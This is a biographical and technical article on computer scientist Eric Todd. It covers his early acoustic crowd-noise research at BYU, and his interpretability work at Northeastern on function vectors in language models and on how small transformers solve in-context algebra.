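# Eric Todd: career and research on how language models represent tasks

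## Education, early research and doctoral work at Northeastern

Eric Todd is a computer scientist who studies how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work internally. His field, mechanistic interpretability, is the study of how computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. He began a PhD at Northeastern University's Khoury College of Computer Sciences in Boston in 2022, advised by David Bau. He is best known for a paper from early in his second year there.

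*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that when a language model reads a few examples of a task, such as pairs of opposite words, a small part of the network carries a compact code for the task. Todd and his colleagues could extract this code, a list of numbers they named a function vector. Adding it while the model was working on quite different text often made the model do the same task. Researchers had known since 2020 that language models pick up tasks from examples, but they did not fully understand the computation. The function vector gave them one part of it that they could isolate and test. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), including Todd, described a second kind of task code and compared it with function vectors. Todd also led the work on *In-Context Algebra*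 (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), in which the team trained small models on algebra problems whose symbols change meaning from one sequence to the next and worked out which methods the models had learned.

### Brigham Young University

Todd completed a BS in Applied and Computational Mathematics at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Provo, Utah, in April 2020, with minors in computer science and statistics. He began his first research in February 2018 with Mark Transtrum in the physics department, in a group studying whether a computer could judge a crowd's mood from its noise, and stayed until August 2020. Todd writes in his April 2023 CV that he recorded audio at more than 25 BYU sporting events, helped set the guidelines for labelling it, and developed the plots that the group used to interpret its results.

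This work led to two papers. Todd was fifth of nine authors on the first, *Classifying crowd behavior at collegiate basketball games using acoustic data* (Butler, Pedersen and colleagues, 2018). It analysed a little over 18 hours of sound from nine basketball games, part of the more than 160 hours that the group had recorded at 54 games in several sports. The microphone usually sat beside the shot clock on the backboard. The group labelled the crowd's responses by hand as cheering, applause, distraction noise (the noise fans make while an opponent shoots a free throw), positive or negative chants, singing, or silence. They then cut the sound into half-second blocks and computed several hundred numbers for each block, many of them measuring the sound level in each of 93 narrow frequency bands and how fast those levels were changing.

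K-means clustering, which groups similar items without labels, gave six clusters. Four corresponded to levels of crowd involvement, from near silence to screaming, and two to softer and louder music from the band or the loudspeakers. The group also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees trained on the hand labels, and it performed well on averaged crowd signals. Butler and colleagues called the work a proof of concept, which seems right, since the clusters separated crowd noise by how worked up the crowd was and put loud cheering and booing together.

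Todd led the second paper, which tried the approach on a very different crowd. *Automatic detection of instances of focused crowd involvement at recreational events* (Todd, Cook and colleagues, 2019) used four hours of sound from a float in the Muses parade at the 2019 New Orleans Mardi Gras. The recorder sat in a cup that hung from the side of the float in a nylon stocking. The goal was to detect "focused" involvement, a concentrated effort by the crowd rather than just loudness, so that riders could throw beads to the spectators making that effort.

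The basketball clusters could not single out the important moments of the parade, because more than 65% of the recording fell into the clusters for moderate and high involvement. A parade crowd cheers all the time, and each spectator is within range of the microphone for only about 15 seconds, while at a game the same people sit near it for two hours and are sometimes quiet and sometimes wild.

Todd and colleagues therefore went back to the louder crowd noise from the basketball games and split it into three new groups, using eight other measures of the sound. One group held the screaming that follows a notable play. It stood out on spectral flux, which is high when the spectrum changes a lot from moment to moment, and spectral slope, which is high when the energy falls off steeply towards the highest frequencies. They found no such group in the parade sound, so they set thresholds for flux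 and slope and marked the half-seconds that exceeded both. Nobody had labelled the parade recording by hand, so these are only the most likely moments of focused cheering. BYU researchers continued this work after Todd left. Cutler, Bickmore and colleagues (2025), with Transtrum still among them, returned to men's basketball in *Explainable machine learning models for classifying reactions within crowd noise*.

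In the summer of 2019, Todd also worked as a machine-learning intern in BYU's enrolment office on Early Alert, a system that predicts in the first weeks of a semester which students are likely to fail, so that support staff can contact them. In his 2023 CV, he says he expanded and improved a model and halved its training time, while in a 2024 CV he says he developed the system. By 2024, most academic advisors and support offices at BYU were using it.

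After graduating, Todd stayed at BYU and switched from working on sound to working on images. From September 2020 to August 2022 he was a research assistant to Ryan Farrell in the computer science department, working on fine-grained visual classification, which means telling apart categories that look alike, such as two species of sparrow. He studied ways to divide a pictured object into its parts without hand-labelled training data, and to cope when something blocks the view. He spent the summer of 2022 as a remote intern with the Air Force Research Laboratory and Wright State University, mentored by Oliver Nina of the laboratory. He again worked on fine-grained classification, this time with self-supervised learning, in which a model gets its training signal from the images themselves. His 2024 CV lists no publications from either project. He also started a master's degree in computer science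 under Farrell, which his 2023 CV lists as "Incomplete - left to pursue PhD".

### Bau's lab and the doctorate

Todd arrived at Khoury College in September 2022, the same year that Bau joined it as an assistant professor. According to his CV, Bau worked for about two decades as a software engineer, mostly at Microsoft and Google, before finishing a PhD at MIT in 2021 with a thesis on dissecting neural networks.

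Bau's lab studies the structure of trained deep networks to find what they have learned and where they store it. He considers this a fundamental research question and also groundwork for a kind of software engineering in which people and models teach each other. In January 2025, he told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that he cares about transparency "because we have responsibility for the systems we make".

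The lab's researchers often intervene in a network instead of only observing it. In 2022 Kevin Meng, Bau and two colleagues changed a small set of weights (the numbers set by training) in the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then applied the false fact in other contexts. Todd's function-vector work uses related methods to study tasks rather than facts. Experiments like these need access to a model's internals, which commercial services rarely give. Bau also directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that lets outside researchers read and change the internal values of large open models.

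Todd says on his personal page that he is interested in the learned structure of large neural networks and how their internal representations let them generalise so well. His Khoury College of Computer Sciences profile, *Eric Todd*, adds the practical aim of controlling language and vision models better so that they fit users' needs. However, he listed vision as a research area in his 2023 CV and had dropped it by 2024, and neither of the two papers he led at Northeastern deals with images.

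He has been a teaching assistant since his undergraduate years. At BYU he helped teach mathematics courses on analysis, algorithms and Python, and later computer science courses on machine learning, deep learning and computer vision. At Northeastern he assisted in Practical Neural Networks in spring 2024. That year he also reviewed for ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published both the function vectors paper and the algebra paper, and for the first workshop on in-context learning at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. In April 2024 he discussed function vectors with Bau and a fellow student, Koyena Pal, on *Opening AI's Black Box*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In May he presented the function vectors paper at ICLR and gave an invited talk on it at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute.

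The NSF and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported Todd's part in the function-vector research. Open Philanthropy later supported his work on the algebra paper under its new name, Coefficient Giving. The NSF also helped fund that paper, but Todd and colleagues list only Rohit Gandikota and Bau as supported by its grant.

Yang and colleagues listed Todd's affiliation as Northeastern in April 2026, which is the last firm date for his position. Bau's CV, from some time between June and October 2026, still lists him first among PhD students advised, but does not separate current students from former ones. Todd's personal page still describes him as a "third-year PhD student", which was correct for 2024–25. Anyone who started in September 2022 and is still enrolled would now be in a fifth year.

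### One antonym prompt, step by step

One prompt is enough to introduce the few technical terms that Todd's research relies on. Given "hot : cold, tall : short, early :", a capable language model continues with "late".

The model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most language models are transformers, a neural network design that processes text through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights on which Todd and colleagues ran many of their tests, has 28 layers. At each layer the transformer holds a vector of numbers for every token, the token's hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state but adds to it. For the last token in the prompt, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

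$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network that works on each token separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Attention heads move information from some tokens to others, and GPT-J has 16 of them in each layer. In this example, the model has to predict "late" at the final colon. A colon on its own contains no information about the word "early" or the pairs before it, so any information about them in the final hidden state must have come through attention heads. After the last layer, the model converts that hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next.

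The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer it from the two pairs. It does this without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Without the pairs, "early :" is a zero-shot prompt, a question with no worked examples, and the model might continue with "morning" or almost anything else.

To find out which heads carry the task, researchers use activation patching, which means copying an internal value from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. Suppose they run the original prompt and save one head's output at the final colon. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, giving "hot : short, tall : cold, early :", which makes "late" less likely. Finally, they run the shuffled prompt again, replacing that head's output with the saved one and letting the model compute the rest as usual. If the patch raises the probability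 of "late" from 5% to 20%, that head accounts for a gain of 15 percentage points. If the probability doesn't change, the head probably doesn't carry the task.

The output saved from a single prompt might contain the word "late" itself and nothing about opposites in general, so Todd and colleagues patched in each head's average output over many antonym prompts with different words.

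## Function vectors: how a language model represents a task shown by examples

Todd wanted to know how in-context learning works and whether it happens in an identifiable part of the network. Todd and colleagues asked whether any hidden state encodes the task itself, and they wanted causal evidence because a correlation would not settle the question. If a vector encodes "give the opposite", adding it while the model reads unrelated text should make the model give opposites there too.

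When Bau announced the paper on his blog in October 2023, he noted that neural networks learn to represent many concepts as data and asked whether they also learn to represent functions that way. He compared the question to a discovery by the logician Alonzo Church, who showed in 1936 how much more powerful a function becomes when it can treat other functions as data.

### From example prompts to one vector

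In a crude first attempt, the team averaged GPT-J's hidden state after layer 12 at the last token of many antonym prompts, and added this average to the hidden state on a prompt with no examples. GPT-J then gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. But a hidden state contains much more than the task, so the team looked for the attention heads that carry the task information.

For each task $t$ they took a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with ten examples each, and averaged every head's output at the last token:

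$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Then they patched these averages, one head at a time, into 25 prompts per task with shuffled answers. If $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt with correct answer $y$, and $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$, the head's causal indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

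The average indirect effect is the mean of this number over the shuffled prompts $\tilde P_t$ of each task, and then over the set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\; \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

For GPT-J the team used 18 tasks here. The best of its 448 heads raised the probability of the right answer by only about five percentage points, which is rarely enough to change a prediction. So they took the ten heads with the highest scores, the set $\mathcal{A}$, and added their averages together:

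$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

This sum is the function vector for task $t$. To use it, they add it to the last token's hidden state, $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$, about a third of the way up the network (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). They can sum the outputs of heads from different layers because nearby layers share much the same space of vectors.

The choice of ten heads is a judgement. In GPT-J, the gains level off at about ten heads for most tasks, though some tasks keep improving with more, and the team used 100 for the largest model. Todd found about ten heads for antonyms, then found largely the same ones for other tasks. Bau said on The Cognitive Revolution that this surprised him. He could have imagined a few heads that specialise in antonyms, but these seemed to serve tasks in general. They mostly attend to the answers in the examples.

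### How well the vectors work

Todd and colleagues tested over 40 fairly simple tasks on five models with 6 to 70 billion weights: GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and three sizes of Llama 2. They reported most results for six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating a word from English to French, and forming past tenses and plurals. When prompts contained no examples, adding the function vectors raised average accuracy over these six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. Adding the average hidden state instead, as in the first attempt, raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%.

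These percentages count only questions that the model answered correctly when it had ten examples. So 57.5% means that the vector let GPT-J answer somewhat more than half of the questions it could answer with examples. The team also tested GPT-J on the full set of questions, including those it had missed with ten examples, and accuracy dropped only slightly, on a few tasks.

On 34 further tasks, the vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in the largest Llama 2. But in GPT-J they did little for finding synonyms, judging the sentiment of a film review, or naming an athlete's sport.

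The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences, not just lists of word pairs. Given 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the opposite of x within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. The vector could override the plain sense of a sentence. With it, GPT-J wrote that the word "erroneous" can be understood as a synonym for "correct". The French vector sometimes had effects that its examples had not shown. The examples contained only single words, but GPT-J continued in French after translating "knight" as "chevalier". Results varied with the wording, and the past-tense vector reached 67.2% with one sentence and 16.1% with another.

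Anyone who can edit a model's hidden states can use a function vector. In their ethics statement, Todd and colleagues say they want to make large models easier to audit, understand and control, but warn that the same transparency could help bad actors inject or amplify functions that cause undesirable behaviour.

### More than a list of likely answers

A simpler explanation to rule out is that the vector just shifts one word's representation to another's by a fixed amount, or makes certain words, such as the names of capital cities, more likely.

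A fixed shift between word representations cannot explain antonyms. Suppose that adding $v$ to the representation of "big" gives "small". "Big" is also the opposite of "small", so adding $v$ again should give "big". Then $2v = 0$, so $v = 0$, and the two words would have the same representation. Yet a single antonym function vector makes the model answer in both directions. The same argument applies to days of the week, because moving forward one day at a time from Sunday eventually leads back to Sunday.

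To test the second possibility, the team converted the vectors directly into probabilities for words, as a model does with its last hidden state. The capitals vector gave Moscow, Bangkok and Paris among its top words, and the antonym vector gave words that suggest reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate". The team then replaced the original vectors with new ones that matched their probabilities for the top 100 words. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms and from 44.7% to 4.8% on French. It fell less on capitals, from 83.2% to 58.1%, so for that task a list of likely answers accounts for much of the vector's effect.

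Matching all 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary raised accuracy on the antonym task to 39.6%, but the rebuilt vectors still did worse than the originals on all six tasks.

Adding the vector has the strongest effect in the network's early and middle layers and almost no effect in the late ones. If the vector simply made certain words more likely, adding it in the late layers should work as well as adding it earlier. This is further evidence that the vector only triggers the task, and that later layers find the answer, such as a word's opposite or a country's capital.

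This fits how Todd described transformers on The Cognitive Revolution. He said that each attention head, besides moving information between tokens, works in a small subspace, which makes it a natural bottleneck. In his view, roughly the first half of the network infers the task from the context, and the second half uses that to predict a token. Most of the heads he found are near the middle of the network.

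Bau was less sure that this is the final level of description. "We don't know yet what is the right level of abstraction," he said. He called function vectors one proposal for looking at a dozen heads together. Summing the heads blurs the differences between them, and he thought there might be more structure at a higher level.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

Todd and colleagues also tried arithmetic on the vectors. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". The task First-Copy is to repeat the first item, Italy. Last-Copy is to repeat the last, France, and First-Capital is to name the capital of the first, Rome. Subtracting First-Copy from First-Capital should cancel "take the first item" and leave something like "name the capital". Adding Last-Copy should then supply "take the last item":

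$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

With this vector and no examples, the model should answer "Paris". The table shows how often the model answered correctly, this time out of all questions, on this task and on translating the last word of a list into French.

| Task and model | Ten examples | Vector extracted directly | Vector from arithmetic |
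|---|---|---|---|
| Last-Capital, GPT-J | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Last-Capital, Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Last-Capital, Llama 2 70B | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Last-English-French, GPT-J | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Last-English-French, Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Last-English-French, Llama 2 70B | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

In GPT-J, arithmetic on function vectors did almost twice as well on capitals as giving the model ten real examples. In the middle-sized Llama 2, it did much worse than either alternative. Translation failed in all three models.

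Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word and transforming it may be separate mechanisms that different vectors can trigger together. That would explain the successes but not the poor results with French, because translating the last word involves the same two steps as naming its capital. The problem is probably the vectors themselves, since the one extracted directly for this task also did badly, and even the vector for translating a single word was weak in the largest Llama 2.

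### Hendel and colleagues' task vectors

Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson independently found much the same phenomenon, and their preprint, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, appeared on the same day as Todd and colleagues'. Their method is simpler. According to Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Hendel and colleagues run a prompt with examples and a dummy question, and save the whole hidden state at one layer, at the last token before the answer. They then use it to overwrite the hidden state at the same place in a zero-shot prompt. They have to search for the best layer, but not for heads.

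Overwriting erases what the model had computed for that token up to that layer, while adding a function vector preserves it. Todd's team got the 9.5% result by adding average hidden states rather than overwriting with them, so it provides little evidence about task vectors.

### Tests by other groups

GPT-J came out in 2021 and Llama 2 in 2023, and both are now far behind current models. Other researchers have since tested function vectors on newer models and harder tasks, and looked more closely at the attention heads involved.

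Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and copy what followed it. Many researchers had taken them to be the main mechanism of in-context learning. Only three of Todd's ten heads in GPT-J behave like induction heads on random repeated text.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The top 2% of heads of each kind had no overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. They then disabled heads by replacing each head's output with an average over many tasks. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing function-vector heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing induction heads greatly reduced accuracy.

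The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt picked those for their effect on answers and picked induction heads for where they attend. They reduced this bias in part by using separate tasks for picking heads and for measuring the damage. They also explain why earlier studies had pointed to induction heads. Some of those studies measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and on that measure induction heads matter more in all but the smallest models.

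In the Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved during training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps a model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They leave it to future work to test this by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

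Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) propose an explanation for why the vectors work in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. They distinguish heads that recognise the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", from heads that favour the correct one. They argue that the hidden state on a zero-shot prompt does not point towards the possible answers, and that a vector built from recognition heads corrects this. Most of their tests use classification tasks with only a few labels. The explanation fits less easily with antonyms, where almost any word could be an answer and matching the top 100 words restored almost nothing.

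An experiment on a very small model gives it some support. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) injected a capitals vector into GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The model named a capital city on all 120 questions, so the vector had fixed the kind of answer, but the model almost never supplied the right capital.

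They mainly wanted to find the heads without patching. They first used each head's average behaviour over a large body of text to estimate what it would typically add at a colon. They then subtracted this estimate from the head's average output on the task's prompts and chose the heads with the largest difference. This took one run per prompt and needed no shuffled answers. In GPT-J, the method picked four to seven of Todd's ten heads, and the resulting vectors worked as well as Todd's.

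In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the two methods had only two or three heads out of ten in common. When Adler and colleagues summed the heads' average outputs, as Todd does, their heads scored 0.79 on antonyms, against 0.57 for heads found by patching. On capitals, their heads scored 0.01 against 0.91. Averaged over all six tasks, the two complete methods are almost level, at about 0.39 and 0.38, which hides how often one works where the other fails. The best result on antonyms, 0.82, came from heads found by patching with the typical output subtracted. So in this model, at least, Todd's procedure does not always find the heads that make the best vector.

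Results on newer models are mixed too. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind got function vectors to work on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 but not on Google's Gemma 3, although Hendel's task vectors worked on both model families. They suspect that hidden states in Gemma 3 grow so large in the later layers that the added vector is too small by comparison to have much effect, and that scaling it up might help.

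They also found limits to both kinds of vector. Neither kind could reliably get the models to count the colours in a short list, even though the models learned to do so from examples. When a task had several unrelated parts, such as giving the opposite of one word and then the maker of a product, the vector usually produced only the first part. The vectors rarely worked unless the researchers took them from the token just before the answer, although a simple classifier could identify the task from nearly any token after the first example.

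Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested function vectors and task vectors on two negation tasks, using GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. One task was to find the negating word in a sentence, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". The other was to find its scope, the words it negates. Like Todd, they counted only questions the model answered correctly with ten examples. At the best layers, the vectors recovered about 90% of these in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B for the negating word, but between 0% and 50% for the scope. Task vectors did better on scope than function vectors.

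Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may have difficulty inferring scope from examples, or identifying the task as extracting several words. Neither explanation seems complete. With ten examples, Qwen3-4B copied out the scope correctly 76.0% of the time, more often than it found the negating word. In GPT-J, the function vector had only a slight effect even when the answer was just the last word in the scope.

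## In-context algebra: reasoning with symbols that have no fixed meaning

The function-vector prompts used ordinary words such as "hot" and "cold", so it is hard to tell how much a model infers from the prompt and how much it had already learned about the words. For *In-Context Algebra*, Todd and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences in which letters have no fixed meaning. The letter "g" might stand for different things in different sequences, and the only clue to its meaning is how it combines with other letters.

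On his lab's website, Bau writes that the project "extends the Function Vectors line into the domain of purely symbolic in-context learning". As in the function vectors work, the team patched attention heads to find out what a model takes from context, but they did not extract function vectors from the algebra models.

### The task

The letters stand for elements of finite groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into an element of the same set. One element, the identity, leaves every other element unchanged when combined with it. Each element has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity. The operation is also associative, meaning $(xy)z = x(yz)$.

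The hours on a clock form a cyclic group under addition. Five hours after 9 is 2, adding 12 changes nothing, and 7 is the inverse of 5. The rotations and reflections of a regular polygon form a dihedral group, in which order matters. Turning a square and then flipping it can give a different result from flipping it first.

Todd and colleagues used eight cyclic and three dihedral groups, with 3 to 10 elements each. For each training sequence, they picked one or more groups, randomly assigned the elements to letters from a set of 16, and wrote out 200 facts such as "ab = c". They made a new assignment for each sequence, so a letter's meaning could change from one sequence to the next. They trained their main model, which has four layers with eight attention heads each, to predict the next token.

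The model can solve much of this task by copying, because by the end of a 200-fact sequence, about 90% of queries repeat a fact it has already seen. The team therefore also tested it on sequences in which neither the queried pair nor its reverse appears earlier. Given enough facts, the model still reached near-perfect accuracy, though it needed more facts for larger groups. This ability arose abruptly during training.

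### Arithmetic with fixed symbols

Most earlier studies of small transformers and arithmetic gave each symbol one fixed meaning. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a recent example, in which a network is trained on 40% of the multiplication table for the 120 ways of rearranging five objects and must fill in the other 8,640 entries. The test pairs are new, but the rearrangements in them all appear in training, so during training the network can store useful information about each rearrangement in that rearrangement's embedding, the vector that represents a token before any processing.

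For addition that wraps around like a clock, this information often takes the form of positions on circles. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer did such sums. If the numbers wrap around at $p$, the model can represent a number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number. Adding then becomes rotating:

$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb) = \cos(w(a+b))$$

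A full turn around the circle returns to the starting point, just as numbers in modular arithmetic wrap back to zero. Researchers call these circular encodings Fourier representations, and a model typically uses several values of $k$ at once. Nanda's model first memorised its training examples, then developed the circular method, and finally discarded what it had memorised. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that the random training seed can determine whether a model learns the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm, both of which rely on circles.

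Todd and colleagues list several studies that found similar geometry in large language models, including one that found numbers arranged along a helix. But Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that large models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each cover some cases.

A model cannot give a letter a fixed place on a circle if the letter's meaning changes from one sequence to the next. It would have to rebuild the circle from the facts each time or find another method.

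### Copying, identity and elimination

The team proposed five methods and, for each one, built test sequences that include the facts the method needs but exclude easier ways to get the answer. They then looked inside the model for four of the methods.

The first two are forms of copying. To find the heads responsible, Todd and colleagues took each head's output at the final equals sign of a sequence with a repeated fact and patched it into a sequence without one. Head 3.6, in the last layer, had an average indirect effect of 0.91, and no other head exceeded 0.08. It attends to the answer of the earlier fact and copies it, much as an induction head would. If the query is "kc =" and the sequence contains "ck = f" but not "kc = f", the same head copies the f, with an average effect of 0.48.

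It does this even where order matters. On dihedral sequences that contained only the reversed fact, the letter that head 3.6 promoted most was the one it attended to most 97% of the time, but the right answer only 32.5% of the time. Other parts of the model have to correct these errors. When the team added a false duplicate next to the true fact, the head promoted both answers.

The third method uses the identity. If "dc = c" appears in a sequence, d must be the identity, so the answer to "dp =" is p. In the model, head 3.1 promotes both letters in the query, d and p. Head 3.6, the copying head, attends to earlier facts that contain the identity and demotes d, which leaves p.

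Todd and colleagues tested the first step by steering the model. The output of the last attention layer differs between queries with and without an identity, mostly along a single direction, whichever letters and group are involved. They steered the model along this direction on 5,000 queries that contained no identity. It then answered with one of the two query letters 99.2% of the time and showed almost no preference between them. To create a preference, they also planted a false fact that made one query letter look like the identity. When the left-hand letter was marked, the model chose the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time, and when the right-hand letter was marked, it chose the left-hand letter 79.6% of the time. Steering in the opposite direction mostly undid the confusion caused by a false fact on its own, and the model answered correctly 97.0% of the time.

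The fourth method is elimination, or closure-based cancellation. Suppose a, b and c make up one group, the sequence contains "ba = b" and "bc = a", and the query is "bb =". The answer must be a, b or c, because combining two elements of a group always gives another element of that group. It cannot be b or a, because in a group $bx = by$ only if $x = y$. (Multiplying both sides on the left by the inverse of b shows why.) So two different letters after b can never give the same answer:

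$$S_{\text{closure}} - S_{\text{cancel}} = \{a,b,c\} - \{a,b\} = \{c\}$$

A sudoku player uses the same reasoning to fill the last empty square in a row.

Two heads seem to do much of the elimination. Head 3.2 attends mainly to the answers of facts that share the query's left letter, and head 3.4 to those that share its right letter. Both demote the letters they attend to. Because the elimination is spread over several heads, the team looked for a subspace (a small set of directions in the layer's output) that encodes the list of candidates.

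Their test mixed two sequences. Suppose the first has candidates a, b and c and has ruled out b and c, so its answer is a. The second has candidates a, b, d and e and has ruled out a, b and d, so its answer is e. Moving only the first list of candidates into the second sequence should give c, which is the answer to neither. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of the last attention layer on the two sequences, and $W$ projects onto the subspace, the team replaced $h_2$ with

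$$W h_1 + (I - W)h_2$$

They trained $W$ to make the model give the expected mixed answer. With 16 of 1,024 dimensions, it succeeded 99.8% of the time. A second subspace did the same for the eliminated letters, but only after the team removed queries involving an identity from its training data. With those queries included, it reached only about 75%, which suggests that the model solves identity queries differently.

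### How much these methods explain

The fifth method is associativity. From "cd = b", "ac = e" and "ed = f", it follows that ab = f, because $ab = a(cd) = (ac)d = ed$. The model is much worse at this than at the other four. The table shows its accuracy on each set of test sequences.

| Method tested | 5 facts | 25 facts | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
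| Commutative copying | 92% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Identity | 94% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Cancellation | 57% | 94% | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Associativity | 65% | 66% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 40% |

Accuracy on the last two falls in long sequences, even though the additional facts should help. One possible reason is that long training sequences seldom omit the queried fact, so the model had little practice with cases where it is missing. Accuracy on associativity also varied a lot between models, ranging from 52% to 88% among models of different sizes that learned the task well.

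The team wrote each of the five methods as a short program to measure how many queries they could solve. On ordinary training sequences, the programs together solved 90.4% of queries, most of them by verbatim copying, and the model scored 92.4%. On sequences where neither kind of copying was possible, identity recognition solved 28.7%, cancellation a further 39.1% and associativity another 16.9%, for a total of 84.7%, and the model scored 87.3%. These figures are areas under the accuracy curve, so they average over sequences with different numbers of facts.

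The gap of 2.6 points makes the explanation look more complete than it is. A program that can solve a query does not prove that the model solves it the same way, and the team did not trace associativity inside the model. They did trace identity and cancellation, but these cover only 67.8%. At least 19.5 points of the model's score must therefore come from associativity or something else. Some could come from partial elimination, since a model that has narrowed the answer to two letters will guess right half the time.

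### New groups and the order of learning

Two of the five groups with eight elements were in the training data. The model did about as well on the other three, so it had not simply memorised the multiplication tables of its training groups.

Todd and colleagues then tried structures with fewer rules. A quasigroup obeys cancellation but need not be associative. When copying was impossible, the model's accuracy on quasigroups reached only 50% at 200 facts, but it rose to 100% at around 50 facts on queries that cancellation alone could settle. This is good evidence that the elimination method does not depend on the rest of the group structure. Accuracy was close to zero on magmas, which need only an operation. That failure means little, because the known facts in an arbitrary magma do not determine the missing ones.

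The result for semigroups is harder to interpret. A semigroup must be associative but needs no identity or inverses, and cancellation can fail. The model reached near-perfect accuracy when given enough facts, even though associativity is the rule it learned worst.

The skills appeared in much the same order in every training run. The models first learned where the equals signs and commas go. Next they learned which letters belong together in a group, and at the same time began to promote both letters of a query, which is enough to get about half of the identity queries right. They then learned verbatim copying, followed by commutative copying. Identity recognition and cancellation improved together after that, perhaps because both involve demoting letters, and associativity came last. Models trained on sequences that mixed several groups generalised sooner than models that saw one group at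 a time, although the mixed sequences are harder.

### Is this symbolic reasoning?

Todd and colleagues call these methods symbolic because they depend on relations between letters, not on what any letter means. The steering results and the transfer to new structures support this description for identity recognition and cancellation. The subspace results are weaker evidence about how the model reasons, because the team trained each subspace to produce the expected answers and found it in the last attention layer, just before the output. Each subspace has 16 dimensions, one for each letter in the vocabulary. The results show that the model keeps candidates and eliminated letters separate at that point, but give less evidence of how it compiled the two lists. The detailed analysis of heads also comes from only one model, though other runs showed similar learning curves.

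Todd and colleagues conclude more broadly that a model's strategy depends on whether its symbols have fixed meanings. They base this on a comparison with earlier papers, whose models and tasks also differed in other ways. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison for the identity element. Kvinge and colleagues trained networks on groups with fixed symbols and found no sign that the networks treated the identity as special. Accuracy on queries containing it rose at the same pace as overall accuracy. No network could reliably combine the identity with an element missing from its training data, though this is a severe test because the network had learned nothing about that element. Kvinge and colleagues add that their methods may have missed a concept that was there.

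Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the training data within one task. Their models received three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and had to complete a new example in the same pattern. Li and Webb then replaced the internal code for one pattern with the code for the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. It did so 98% of the time when any token could play either role in training, but almost never when each token had a fixed role. This supports Todd's conclusion, but the picture is complicated by the fact that models trained with fixed roles and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens still gave the right answers when the roles were reversed.

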